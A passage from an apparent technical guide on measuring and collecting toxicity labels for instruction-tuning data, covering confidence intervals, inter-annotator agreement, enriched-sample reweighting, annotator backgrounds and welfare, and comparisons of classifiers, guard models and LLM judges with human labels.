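The solutions are about 0.005% and 1.11%. The common shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors works badly with so few flags. It gives −0.19% to 0.59%, which includes impossible negative rates and roughly halves the upper limit.

If the exact interval applied to all 9.5 million examples, between about 480 and 105,000 of them would be problematic. But that calculation needs a random sample of the whole dataset, and Chitale and colleagues don't explain how they chose the 500. If the 500 came from the 2,000 rated examples, they can represent only the languages and tasks in that set, which account for roughly 540,000 examples, or 6% of UPDESH. The sample would leave out the other eight Indian languages, English and the 7.3 million examples in the reasoning part. Even for the 6%, a simple average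 could be inaccurate, because the task groups have equal quotas in the sample but different sizes in the dataset.

The interval also assumes that every label is correct. If annotators missed half of the problematic examples, the true rate would be about twice the measured rate, and a larger sample wouldn't correct the error.

One flag is also too few to measure agreement. Suppose the flag marked one of the 500 dialogues as toxic, and GPT-4o's labels matched the annotators' on 98% of the dialogues. Kappa would be only about 0.16 if GPT-4o also flagged that dialogue, and about zero if it didn't.

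The check does make it unlikely that problematic content was common, say 5%, in whatever population the 500 represent. Showing that the rate was much lower would take many more labels. When a random sample of $n$ responses has no flags, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the base rate is about $3/n$, so a developer needs about 3,000 responses, all unflagged, to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

### Two people and a judge on 1,050 responses

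Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, had seven open-weight models answer about 6,000 prompts, which produced 41,944 prompt-response pairs. An LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, labeled a response harmful if it complied with a malicious intent. Two people labeled 1,050 of the pairs as well. The corpus isn't an instruction-tuning dataset and the label isn't toxicity in the sense of rudeness, but the published totals are detailed enough to reconstruct the counts:

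| First and second labeler | Both flag | Only the first | Only the second | Neither | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 and Human 2 | 93 | 68 | 10 | 879 | 92.6% | 0.66 |
| Human 1 and judge | 138 | 23 | 25 | 864 | 95.4% | 0.82 |
| Human 2 and judge | 94 | 9 | 69 | 878 | 92.6% | 0.67 |

Human 1 flagged 90% of the responses that Human 2 flagged, but Human 2 flagged only 58% of those that Human 1 flagged. They mostly disagreed about how bad a response has to be before it counts as harmful. With such different flagging rates, kappa couldn't have exceeded 0.75 even if Human 1 had flagged everything that Human 2 did. Agreeing on how to label a few borderline responses would probably help these two more than general retraining, but a developer couldn't work that out from the 92.6% agreement or the kappa of 0.66.

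Mishra and colleagues prefer Randolph's kappa for their imbalanced labels and report 0.87 for the three labelers together. This is their average raw agreement of 93.5%, rescaled so that 50% becomes 0 and 100% becomes 1, so it gives no information beyond the percentages.

The prompts also came with labels, which marked about 53% of them as malicious. In the audit, these labels matched Human 1's response labels on 61% of pairs and Human 2's on 57%, with kappas of 0.24 and 0.17. On the full corpus, they matched the judge's labels on 50.5%, with a kappa of 0.06. Part of the mismatch arises because, for some prompts, "malicious" means prompt injection, an attempt to override a model's instructions, rather than a request for something harmful.

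The prompt label is related to whether the response is toxic, despite a kappa of only 0.06. Because the judge flagged only 3.66% of responses, agreement couldn't have gone much above 51%, however well the labels lined up. The published figures imply that about 97% of the flagged responses were answers to prompts marked malicious. However, at least 93% of the answers to such prompts were safe. A prompt label can therefore help a developer find responses worth reviewing, but it is a poor substitute for labeling the responses themselves.

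### Sampling likely positives, and correcting for it

The judge flagged 163 of the 1,050 audited responses, or 15.5%. A random sample of the same size from the corpus would have had about 38. Mishra and colleagues say they took 150 pairs from each model, which doesn't explain the difference. Their sample resembles an enriched sample, in which a developer deliberately over-represents likely positives.

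The sample often has to be enriched with toxic responses. If 0.2% of responses are toxic, a random sample of 1,000 has about two of them, too few to measure agreement on. A developer can score the whole dataset with a fast classifier and sample heavily from the high-scoring responses. The sample must also include some low-scoring responses, because any toxic ones the classifier missed are among them. The annotators shouldn't see the scores, which could influence their labels.

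The agreement figures then describe the enriched sample, so the developer has to reweight them to describe the dataset. If a group has $N_h$ responses in the dataset and $n_h$ in the sample, each sampled response from that group counts $N_h/n_h$ times. The developer calculates agreement from these weighted counts.

The 1,050 pairs can serve as an example, with the judge's labels defining the two groups. The judge flagged 1,535 responses in the corpus and 163 in the audit, so each flagged response in the audit stands for about 9.4. Each unflagged one stands for about 45.6. For Human 1 and the judge, reweighting changes the results as follows:

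| | In the audit | Reweighted to the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 15.5% | 3.7% |
| Flagged by Human 1 | 15.3% | 5.6% |
| Raw agreement | 95.4% | 96.9% |
| Kappa | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Judge's recall relative to Human 1 | 86% | 55% |

After reweighting, raw agreement rises while kappa falls, and the judge's recall looks much worse. The 23 responses that only Human 1 flagged were a small part of the audit, but they represent about 1,050 responses in the corpus. The published totals only narrow the two humans' reweighted kappa to between 0.46 and 0.65, compared with 0.66 in the audit.

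These corrections depend on the developer knowing how the sample was drawn. The calculation assumes that every response within each group, flagged or unflagged, had the same chance of selection. If Mishra and colleagues chose more prompts from certain sources, the weights are wrong. The recall figure is also imprecise, since random variation in those 23 responses alone would allow anything from about 45% to 66%. A developer should record each response's chance of selection when drawing the sample, because it can be impossible to reconstruct afterward.

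### Agreement in each language

Combining languages can make agreement look better than it is in any one of them. Suppose two annotators both label the same 1,000 responses in each of two languages, and each flags 2% at random in one language and 30% at random in the other. Kappa is zero in each language, but it is 0.15 for the combined 2,000 responses because both annotators flagged more in the same language. A multilingual dataset therefore needs agreement figures for each language, along with the counts.

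Datasets often lack published agreement figures. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) audits 21 resources in Hausa, Swahili and French, counting each language in a dataset as a separate slice, for a total of 25. Only six slices had a published agreement figure for that language's own labels. For one dataset, the omission was defensible because measuring agreement requires more people to read the same abusive text. The audit also lacks an agreement figure for its own ratings, since one person rated each slice, although the researchers reviewed doubtful cases together.

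The six figures come from hate speech datasets and range from 0.13 for a Swahili slice of XTREMESPEECH to 0.75 for the Hausa slice of AfriHate. They aren't all comparable. The 0.75 is a free-marginal measure, in the same family as Randolph's kappa, and with AfriHate's three labels it corresponds to raw agreement of about 83%. AfriHate's Swahili slice scores 0.55. Comparing the two AfriHate slices is safer than comparing either with XTREMESPEECH, though differences in label frequency could still affect the comparison.

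Onuoha and colleagues also show how a summary for a whole collection can hide poor translations in one language. UbuntuGuard, a safety dataset covering ten African languages, used the same translation process and quality threshold for Hausa and Swahili. Its Swahili policy texts scored 93.30 for translation quality, while its Hausa policy texts scored 66.37, below the threshold of 70. The developers released the Hausa texts anyway. For each language, one native speaker had checked 20 pairs.

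Small samples for each language also make it hard to rule out low rates of toxicity. UPDESH had 100 rated dialogues in each of five languages. Even if annotators found no toxicity in the 100 Assamese dialogues, up to about 3% of all Assamese dialogues could still be toxic. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 randomly chosen dialogues per language with none flagged, or 4,200 across all 14 languages.

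## Collecting toxicity labels from human annotators

Annotators can disagree for several reasons, and a low alpha or kappa doesn't show a developer which one to fix. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) distinguishes task errors, ambiguous policy and differing values. An annotator who judges the user's request when the instructions ask about the model's response has made a task error. A policy is ambiguous if people can reasonably read it in different ways. For example, a ban on "offensive language" leaves open whether a response may quote such language in a history lesson. Annotators with differing values understand both the task and the wording but disagree about what is harmful.

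Training and quality checks reduce task errors, and clearer wording reduces ambiguity. Neither resolves differences in values, so the developer has to decide whose judgement the label should follow. Ambiguity is often hard to separate from values. For example, clarifying the rule on quotation also requires deciding how much offense is acceptable in a history lesson.

### Inferring an annotator's rules from the labels

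One way to find the cause is to ask annotators to explain their labels. Oesterling and colleagues object that this takes a lot of extra work and that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Their alternative, the annotator policy model, infers each annotator's rules from the labels alone.

The method starts with a list of 483 concepts that might matter for safety, such as "ammunition". To build the list, the researchers had GPT-4o pick out relevant words and phrases from BeaverTails, then merged similar ones. An embedding model, which measures how close two texts are in meaning, then marks the concepts present in each text, about ten on average. The concepts are factual, so a mention of a weapon counts whether or not it is harmful, and any judgement about harm has to come from the annotator's labels.

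Next, the researchers fit a small model to each annotator's labels. One version is a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{j} w_j c_j\Big), \qquad w_j \geq 0$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if concept $j$ is present and 0 otherwise, $w_j$ is the weight this annotator seems to give it, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. Because no weight is negative, the presence of a concept cannot make "unsafe" less likely, and the constant $b$ makes "safe" the default. The other version is a list of rules, each a combination of concepts, and it flags any response that matches at least one rule. To compare two annotators, the researchers look for rules that appear in only one annotator's list.

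In a controlled test, GPT-4o was told to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the inferred rules differed in just that way. But the models correctly predicted only 71–83% of the labels from five language models acting as annotators, so the rules miss much of how those annotators decided.

Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to human labels from the *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a collection of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. The annotators' task was to judge the chatbot's last response, but some seemed to flag a conversation because the user was offensive, even though the response was fine. The researchers count this as a task error. Other annotators flagged responses that changed the subject instead of objecting, or that asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The researchers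 count these cases as ambiguity because the policy didn't clearly cover them.

The developer still has to work out why an annotator follows an inferred rule. Someone who flags a friendly answer to a racist user may have misread the instructions, or may believe that a chatbot shouldn't be friendly to racists. The method also has trouble with exceptions, because the presence of a concept can never make it judge a response as safer. To learn that an annotator accepts quoted slurs, it would need a list with separate concepts for quoting a slur and using one.

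*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes the simpler method of having annotators record which guidelines they relied on for each item. Annotators may still pick a guideline to justify a label they have already chosen, but picking from a list takes less work than writing an explanation. If two annotators cite the same guideline for opposite labels, that guideline probably needs rewording.

### Four datasets that keep every label

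To study disagreement, researchers need every annotator's label and some information about the annotator. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) collected ratings of social media comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports one study with many annotators and few posts, and another with more posts and fewer annotators. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) uses posts about minorities and women from ToxiGen, an older dataset of machine-written text. DICES is the closest of the four to instruction-tuning data, because its annotators judged a chatbot's responses to users.

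| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Ratings per item | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan | 17,280 | 5 | 0.27 |
| Aroyo and colleagues (DICES-350) | 350 chatbot conversations | 123 | 123 | 0.24 |
| Sap and colleagues, many annotators | 15 posts | 641 | 641 | – |
| Sap and colleagues, many posts | 571 posts | 173 | about 6 | – |
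| Suvarna and colleagues (ModelCitizens) | 6,822 posts, most with added context | 828 | 6 | 0.30–0.47, depending on the group targeted |

The alphas for the Kumar data and DICES come from *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025). They are low partly because of which comments and people the datasets include. In a pilot, Kumar and colleagues found that raters agreed 90% of the time on comments that Perspective scored below 0.1, but only 65% of the time on those scored between 0.5 and 0.6. They then drew half of the final dataset from comments scored between 0.5 and 0.8, which produced more disagreement than a random sample would have.

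Kumar and colleagues also report some form of disagreement on 85% of comments. This figure can be high even when most people agree about each comment. If 80% of people would give the same yes-or-no answer to each one, a group of five raters would still disagree on about two-thirds of comments.

Some of the disagreement in DICES probably comes from carelessness. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 annotators for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. Xu and colleagues list all 123, so their alpha probably includes those 19. If the 19 agreed with everyone else only by chance, the alpha for the other 104 would be roughly 0.34. Oesterling and colleagues also describe the data as coming from 123 annotators. An annotator who clicked at random would still get a set of inferred "rules", so careless annotators should be removed before anyone interprets the rules.

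DICES also includes labels from in-house safety experts, which differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations. The experts were usually stricter. On 30% of conversations they chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe", while the reverse happened on only 4%. The experts also write guidelines for other raters, so they presumably know how the policy should apply to unclear cases. Their labels are a better reference for a developer enforcing a fixed policy, but the crowd's are more useful for learning what ordinary users accept.

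### Which annotators find which content toxic

Each post in ModelCitizens has six ratings, split evenly between members of the group it is about and outsiders. All of them judged whether the post would be toxic to that group. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts, and outsiders labeled posts toxic more often overall. The direction depended on the group:

| Group the post is about | How outsiders differed from members |
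|---|---|
| Asian people | Gave lower toxicity ratings and more often missed harm that members saw |
| Black people, LGBTQ+ people, women | Gave higher toxicity ratings and more often flagged posts that members considered benign |
| Jewish people | More often flagged posts that members considered benign |
| Latino people, Mexicans, Muslims | Erred in both directions at similar rates |

The overall disagreement rate of 27.5% may have little to do with group membership. Suppose that for each post, three quarters of people would choose the same label, whatever their background. Two panels of three people, each deciding by majority vote, would still disagree on 26% of posts by chance. The differences in direction are better evidence that group membership matters, because chance wouldn't consistently make outsiders stricter about posts on Black people and more lenient about posts on Asian people.

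Suvarna and colleagues also had GPT-4o add a comment before and after some of the posts. With this context, members and outsiders disagreed less about posts on Asian and Black people but more about posts on the other six groups. Annotators who judge generated responses still need to see the user's prompt, but seeing it may not raise their agreement.

Personal experience also affects ratings. In the Kumar data, people who identified as LGBTQ+ had 1.64 times the odds of rating a comment toxic, with other factors held constant, which would raise a 30% chance to about 41%. People who regularly saw others being targeted online had 0.78 times the odds, which would lower a 30% chance to 25%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this second group may have become desensitized.

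Annotators' beliefs seem to matter more to their ratings than their gender or race. Sap and colleagues had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their attitudes. On anti-Black posts, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs gave lower offensiveness ratings, with a correlation of −0.51. Women rated these posts 0.32 standard deviations higher than men, and Black annotators rated them 0.30 higher than white annotators. These gaps are equivalent to correlations of about 0.16 and 0.10. Racist beliefs therefore account for around 26% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.5% for gender and 1% for race. The order of the questions may have exaggerated the link with beliefs, since people who had just dismissed a racist post might answer the later questions to match.

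Sap and colleagues also studied posts in African American English, which toxicity classifiers often wrongly flag as toxic. In the study with more posts, conservative annotators rated these posts as more offensive and more racist than liberal annotators did. To the researchers' surprise, white and Black annotators did not differ significantly. But only about 83 of the 641 annotators in that comparison were Black. The estimated gap between the two groups is 0.14 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.4, so it could be as large as the gap for anti-Black posts.

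The effect of annotator gender depends on the material too. *Like trainer, like bot?* (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017) found that women rated Wikipedia comments less toxic than men did, but only by 0.043 points on a five-level scale. Women also agreed with each other slightly less, with an alpha of 0.47 against 0.49 for men. In ModelCitizens, women again gave lower ratings than outsiders to posts about women, whereas in Sap's study they gave higher ratings than men to anti-Black posts. A developer therefore can't correct for a mostly male panel by assuming that men are too lenient. For the Wikipedia comments, classifiers trained on men's labels and on women's labels caught nearly the same share of toxic comments when tested on the same data.

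### How much disagreement can groups explain?

In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) tested whether annotators' backgrounds could account for most of their disagreement. They call a comment polarized when its ratings form separate peaks, such as several 1s and several 5s with little in between. If the split came from a difference between groups, each group's own ratings should have a single peak. For each comment, they therefore looked for any set of three or more raters whose ratings weren't polarized. When no such set exists, no way of grouping the raters can fully explain the disagreement, whether by gender, politics or a trait nobody recorded.

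They found such comments in the Kumar and Sap datasets but none in DICES. They suggest that five or six raters per comment may be too few to include the people who would have explained the split, and that DICES is less polarized.

A simpler explanation for the contrast is the difference in answer scales. On a five-point scale, ratings of 1, 3 and 5 from three people already count as fully polarized. DICES labels have only three possible values (no, unsure and yes), so any five raters must include either three who gave the same answer or three who each gave a different one. Both patterns count as unpolarized under the measure. The result for DICES is therefore zero by definition and can't be evidence that groups explain its disagreements.

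The Kumar and Sap result shows that five or six ratings are often too few to trace disagreement over a comment to any group. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos could still detect group differences over a whole dataset. These included significant differences by ethnicity in the Kumar data and both parts of DICES, and by gender in the Sap data and DICES-990, a companion set of 990 conversations. The effects in DICES were small, at most 0.14 in magnitude on a scale from −1 to 1. Xu and colleagues similarly found that demographics predicted ratings well in the Kumar data but poorly in DICES.

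Annotators' backgrounds thus affect toxicity labels, but the effect is often small, and much of the disagreement remains after accounting for them. Oesterling and colleagues, who found different rules for different age and education groups, warn against using such findings to predict what an individual will think or to claim that identity causes the difference. Balancing a panel by age, race and gender won't remove most of the disagreement, but it is still worthwhile because it prevents one group's views from dominating.

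### Asking for an opinion or for a ruling

Dataset makers can ask annotators for their own opinions or tell them to apply someone else's standard. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call these approaches descriptive and prescriptive, and urge dataset makers to choose one explicitly. Disagreement between annotators is part of what descriptive annotation is meant to measure, while in prescriptive annotation it means that somebody made a mistake or that the guidelines need work.

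Screening generally requires prescriptive instructions, because the developer has to apply one policy to every response. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) also recommends them for content moderation. The disagreement in the Kumar and Sap studies is a poor guide to what a screening team should expect, because Sap and colleagues chose to ask for perceptions rather than impose a definition, and Kumar's participants also relied on their own idea of toxicity.

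With descriptive instructions, the choice of word can affect what annotators flag. Before their main survey, Kumar and colleagues asked people what they look for when deciding whether a comment is "hateful", "offensive" or "toxic". About 10% of those asked about "toxic" mentioned comments that were off-topic or not constructive, but none of those asked about "hateful" did. If a developer doesn't define "toxic", annotators may flag some responses for being unhelpful.

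In Hou's study of 400 tweets, two annotators who answered an open question about whether a tweet was toxic or offensive reached a kappa of 0.52. Two others reached 0.75 using written criteria, under which a tweet was toxic only if it was aggressive and aimed at someone else. The instructions probably helped, but the second pair were also both linguistics students trained on the guidelines, while the first pair were a marketing student and a linguistics student. The criteria also seem to have changed what counted as toxic, because labels from the two approaches matched poorly, with kappas of 0.29 to 0.40.

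A detailed policy can increase agreement without improving the labels, because it can make every annotator repeat the same mistake. Sap and colleagues point out that some hate speech datasets with detailed definitions still have a racial bias against African American English. A short descriptive pilot can help find such problems. The developer collects annotators' own opinions on a few hundred responses, looks at the ones they disagree on, and writes rules for those cases before the prescriptive labeling begins.

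### Who should label, and how many people per response

The right number of annotators depends on what the labels are for. If a share $p$ of all possible annotators would call a response toxic, the estimate of that share from $n$ annotators has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If 30% of people would call a text toxic, the standard error of the estimated share is about 20 percentage points with five annotators, 10 with twenty and 5 with a hundred. Five annotators therefore give only a rough idea of how divided opinion is.

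Kumar and colleagues chose five ratings per comment after a pilot in which ten people rated each of 200 comments. After two ratings, 37% of comments were within 10% of their ten-person average, and after five, 78% were. The pilot overstates how reliable five ratings are, because the ten-person average includes those same five. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found that reliability improved little beyond about 20 annotators per comment, though only the DICES dataset had enough raters to test larger numbers.

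A prescriptive screen needs fewer annotators because it isn't meant to estimate public opinion. Two trained annotators per response, with more for disputed responses, is a sensible starting point. Extra labels are worth buying when the developer suspects that a particular group reads the content differently. Who the annotators are matters more than how many there are, because a developer can't learn how Black annotators differ from the rest if only one of twenty is Black.

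Most responses can be labeled by annotators who understand the policy and the language, but responses about a particular group also need annotators who know how its members talk. Sap and colleagues recommend including speakers of African American English, or annotators who know that its vocabulary isn't inherently toxic. They also suggest measuring annotators' attitudes with a few short questions and publishing the results with the dataset. Racist beliefs strongly predicted ratings in their study, so these questions may be more informative than demographic questions.

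Quality checks designed for research on toxic content can misjudge annotators of instruction data. Aroyo and colleagues treated giving every item the same label as a sign of poor work. This was reasonable for DICES-350, where about half the conversations had earlier been labeled unsafe. But an annotator who reads 300 ordinary Alpaca responses and flags none of them may be correct. A fairer test is to mix in responses that the developer already knows are toxic and exclude them from the base rate. Timing also helps identify poor work. Aroyo and colleagues looked for annotators who repeatedly took less than half, a third or a quarter of the median time of 120 seconds.

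### An "unsure" option

Without an "unsure" option, annotators have to guess on ambiguous responses, and a developer can't tell these guesses from considered judgements. In DICES, annotators could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" to each safety question. Any "yes" made the overall rating unsafe. If there was no "yes", any "unsure" made it unsure. Only 6% of overall ratings were unsure, so annotators didn't often use the option to avoid deciding. However, this figure excludes any "unsure" given alongside a "yes", so they used the option more often than 6% suggests.

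The developer should also know what the annotator was unsure about. DICES annotators answered a separate question on whether the conversation was in English, comprehensible and on a familiar topic. A screening form could similarly offer "I don't understand this response" and "the policy doesn't cover this" as separate answers. The developer can then send responses the annotator didn't understand to somebody with the right knowledge, and use those the policy doesn't cover to revise the guidelines.

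### Annotator welfare

Reading abuse for hours can harm annotators, and Sap and colleagues cite research that links content moderation to significant psychological harm. For *ToxSyn-PT* (Brito, Dollis and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of machine-written hate speech in Portuguese, annotators received content warnings and could skip items or withdraw at any time without penalty. But people may skip the worst items most often, which would leave those items with fewer labels, and Krippendorff's alpha doesn't correct for this. A developer should therefore record each skip and offer the item to someone else who has agreed to read such material.

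Annotators' pay varies widely. Sap and colleagues paid participants more than the minimum wage. Kumar and colleagues paid $1 for a survey with a median time of 13 minutes, or about $4.60 an hour, below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. Low pay is unfair to people who read abuse for a living and encourages them to rush.

### Checking a model's label or starting from scratch

Labeling every response by hand is slow, so some teams have people review labels assigned by a model. For *BEADS*, Raza, Rahman and Zhang (2024) used GPT-4 to label 50,000 texts from social media and news for bias, toxicity and sentiment. A panel of 12 linguists, social scientists and data scientists then reviewed the labels and settled doubtful cases by consensus. Raza and colleagues call the result "gold-standard", but they report neither an agreement figure nor the share of labels the experts changed, so readers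 can't tell whether the panel corrected many mistakes or approved nearly every label.

Reviewers may simply accept what the model suggests. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found this anchoring among crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous task. The study leaves open whether domain experts would be more willing to overrule a model. BEADS's expert panel may therefore have been less prone to anchoring, but the effect would have to be measured to know.

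Brito and colleagues avoided this problem in ToxSyn-PT by hiding the machine labels from three native Portuguese speakers, who labeled 5,208 sentences from the text alone. The annotators disagreed with about 6% of the machine's toxicity labels and fewer than 1% of its target-group labels. Toxic and non-toxic sentences were about equally common, so 94% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.88. This blind agreement is much stronger evidence that the machine labels are accurate than a reviewer's approval of labels already on display.

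The 6% probably wouldn't carry over to ordinary instruction data. GPT-4o mini wrote most of these sentences in response to requests for either toxic or non-toxic text, which should make many of them easier to label than an unintentionally rude response. The guidelines also had a firm rule for reported speech. A sentence saying that the writer's brother holds a racist belief was toxic unless it went on to reject the belief. Annotators following the condensed MLCommons policy, which permits description without endorsement, might have changed more labels.

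A developer who can't afford to have reviewers label every response without seeing the model's labels can have them do so for a random subset. Suppose, as an invented example, that reviewers change 2% of the model's labels when they can see them, but disagree with the model on 6% of similar responses when they can't. That gap would suggest that reviewers who see the labels accept about two thirds of those they would otherwise dispute. The same people should do both tasks, on different responses, so that the gap doesn't just reflect some reviewers being stricter than others.

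## Labelling with classifiers, guard models and LLM judges

Annotators can read only a small part of a dataset with millions of responses, so models usually label the rest. Each kind of model can be accurate on some text and poor on other text, depending largely on the examples it was trained on and the question it is used to answer.

### How each kind of model arrives at a label

A toxicity classifier is trained on texts that people have labeled, mostly online comments, and gives higher scores to texts that resemble the toxic ones. Perspective was trained on 38 million records and covers 18 languages, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Detoxify covers seven languages and was trained on data from three public Jigsaw competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity.

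The scores run from 0 to 1 and look like probabilities. But Jigsaw normalized Perspective's scores against a set in which half the texts were toxic, which is nothing like instruction data. Suppose a score $s$ were exactly the right probability for that balanced set. In a dataset with base rate $\pi$, the probability $q$ that a response with the same score is toxic would follow from

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{s}{1-s} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

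If 1% of responses are toxic, a response that scores 0.7 has about a 2% chance of being toxic, and one that scores 0.9 has about an 8% chance. These estimates hold only if toxic responses resemble the toxic comments in Jigsaw's set, so the true probabilities could be quite different.

A guard model writes its label as text. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes in detail how to build one. The developers wrote 46 policies, 29 for harmful requests and 17 for harmless ones, with 2,940 subcategories in all, and had language models generate prompts from them. Each harmful subcategory also had harmless prompts on the same topic with similar vocabulary, so that the guard couldn't rely on alarming words alone. The developers then fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models on about 1.2 million examples, using the ordinary instruction-tuning loss with the label in place of the response.

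HaloGuard labels only prompts, so it can't screen responses. Guards that label responses need both harmful and harmless responses as training data. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers often get the harmless ones from models with safety training and the harmful ones from models without it.

An LLM judge needs no extra training, but its labels depend on the question and on how the developer interprets the answer. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Yue and Vance asked Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to classify comments from news sites as "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic", and separately to rate each comment from 0 to 100. For five open models, they measured the probability that each model gave to the two toxic answers. With a cutoff of one half, Qwen2.5-7B flagged 57% of the comments, while human raters had called only 7.6%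 toxic.

### Early comparisons with people

In 2023, Lin and colleagues compared existing tools with human labels on ToxicChat, their set of real prompts to a chatbot:

| Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.7 | 90.9% | 2.7% |
| OpenAI moderation | 84.3% | 11.7% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9% | 22.4% |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% |

The ToxicChat test set contains over 350 toxic prompts, but Perspective's scores are consistent with it flagging only 11 prompts, 10 of them correctly. About 7% of ToxicChat prompts are toxic, so flagging prompts at random would give a precision of about 7%. HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language, had slightly lower precision than that.

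Lin and colleagues attribute the classifiers' poor performance to training on social media, where people post their views directly instead of asking for things. To test this, they trained the same small model on different datasets. Trained on ToxicChat, it had a recall of 69% and a precision of 76%. Trained on six older datasets combined, it had a recall of 37% and a precision of 50%. Some of that gap must come from definitions, since a model trained on ToxicChat also learns what its four annotators meant by "toxic". Counting jailbreaks as toxic explains very little, though, because leaving them out would raise Perspective's recall only to about 3%.

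The threshold explains much more. Lin and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7, as Perspective's website recommended. In their earlier trial, a threshold of about 0.04 had caught 47 of 48 toxic prompts. Perspective was therefore fairly good at ranking these prompts, but the recommended threshold wasted nearly all of that ability. A developer should choose the threshold using labeled responses from the dataset being screened, whatever the documentation recommends.

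Guard models have since improved a lot on this kind of text. The best F1 score in the 2023 comparison was 35%, and the larger HaloGuard model reaches 84.5% on ToxicChat.

Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) made a larger comparison in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, using an instruction-tuning dataset, although volunteers rather than models wrote most of its messages. They correlated Detoxify's scores with human labels for hate speech, sexual content and inappropriate content on 115,153 messages in five languages. Every Detoxify category correlated with at least one human label. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because correlations don't show how many toxic messages Detoxify missed or how many of its flags were wrong.

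Kilcher and colleagues also compared messages that moderators had deleted with those they had kept. Detoxify's average obscenity score was 1.97% for deleted messages and 0.57% for kept ones, and its average score for explicit sexual content was 1.39% and 0.18%. The low averages for deleted messages could mean that few of them were toxic, or that Detoxify missed many that were. Moderators also deleted messages for spam, and removing a message removed all the replies below it, including polite ones, so deletion is a poor reference label for toxicity.

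### Whose mistake is a disagreement?

Comparisons like these assume that the human or benchmark label is correct. Two 2026 studies tested this assumption by re-examining disputed prompts.

For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues had six students relabel 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, the dataset behind the guard model WildGuard. All were hard cases, which a group of classifiers had given a 35–65% probability of being harmful. The students did not see the original labels, which Ferrao and colleagues say came from automated labelers. The two sets of labels matched on 72.5% of the prompts. The students labeled 15.2% of the prompts harmful when the original label was safe, and 12.3% safe when the original label was harmful, so the original labels were neither clearly too strict nor clearly too lenient.

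The students also disagreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.55 on prompts that more than one of them labeled. If about half the prompts were harmful, this corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 78%, so on these prompts an original label agreed with a student nearly as often as another student did.

There is some evidence that the students' new labels are better. Ferrao and colleagues trained the same guard model twice on the same prompts, once with each set of labels, and the new labels raised its average F1 score on other datasets from 0.800 to 0.811. The gain is small. Both the gain and the 27.5% rate of changed labels come from prompts chosen for their difficulty, so that rate shouldn't be applied to the rest of WildGuardMix.

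HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 apparent errors that their guard had made on English benchmarks, using their own policies as the standard. They blamed the benchmark for 731 of these (51.5%) and the guard for 648 (45.6%), and left 41 unresolved. They sided with the guard 77% of the time when it had called a prompt safe that the benchmark labelled harmful, but only 3% of the time when it had flagged a prompt that the benchmark labelled safe.

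Some of the benchmark labels look too strict, such as those for "Write a plan for world domination" and "Tell me a joke about men". Whether others are too strict depends on the developer's policy. For example, one disputed prompt asked for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you", and a developer screening for insults might well want to flag that prompt.

The developers report that correcting the labels lowered the share of harmful prompts the smaller guard missed from 9.5% to 3.1%. They call the corrected figures conservative because they hadn't reviewed every error. But they also hadn't reviewed any prompts on which the guard and the benchmark agreed, so a harmful prompt that both labelled safe still counts as a success. A review of disagreements should therefore include a random sample of agreements and hide both labels from the reviewers, as Ferrao and colleagues did with the original labels.

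### LLM judges and the word "you"

Yue and Vance found that overall agreement figures had hidden how often Claude Haiku wrongly flagged comments as toxic. They compared language models with crowd raters on 1.25 million news comments, counting a comment as toxic if at least half its raters did. Haiku flagged 22% of comments, almost three times as many as the raters called toxic. Even if it had caught every toxic comment, only slightly more than a third of its flags could have been correct by the raters' standard.

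Many of the false positives contained the word "you". Among comments that the raters considered acceptable, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a second-person word and 51% of those with four or more. It labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

Comments that address someone are more often hostile, so some increase in the false-positive rate would be reasonable. To see how much, Yue and Vance compared one randomly chosen rater with the majority of the others. The single rater's false-positive rate also rose, but only from 6% to 10%.

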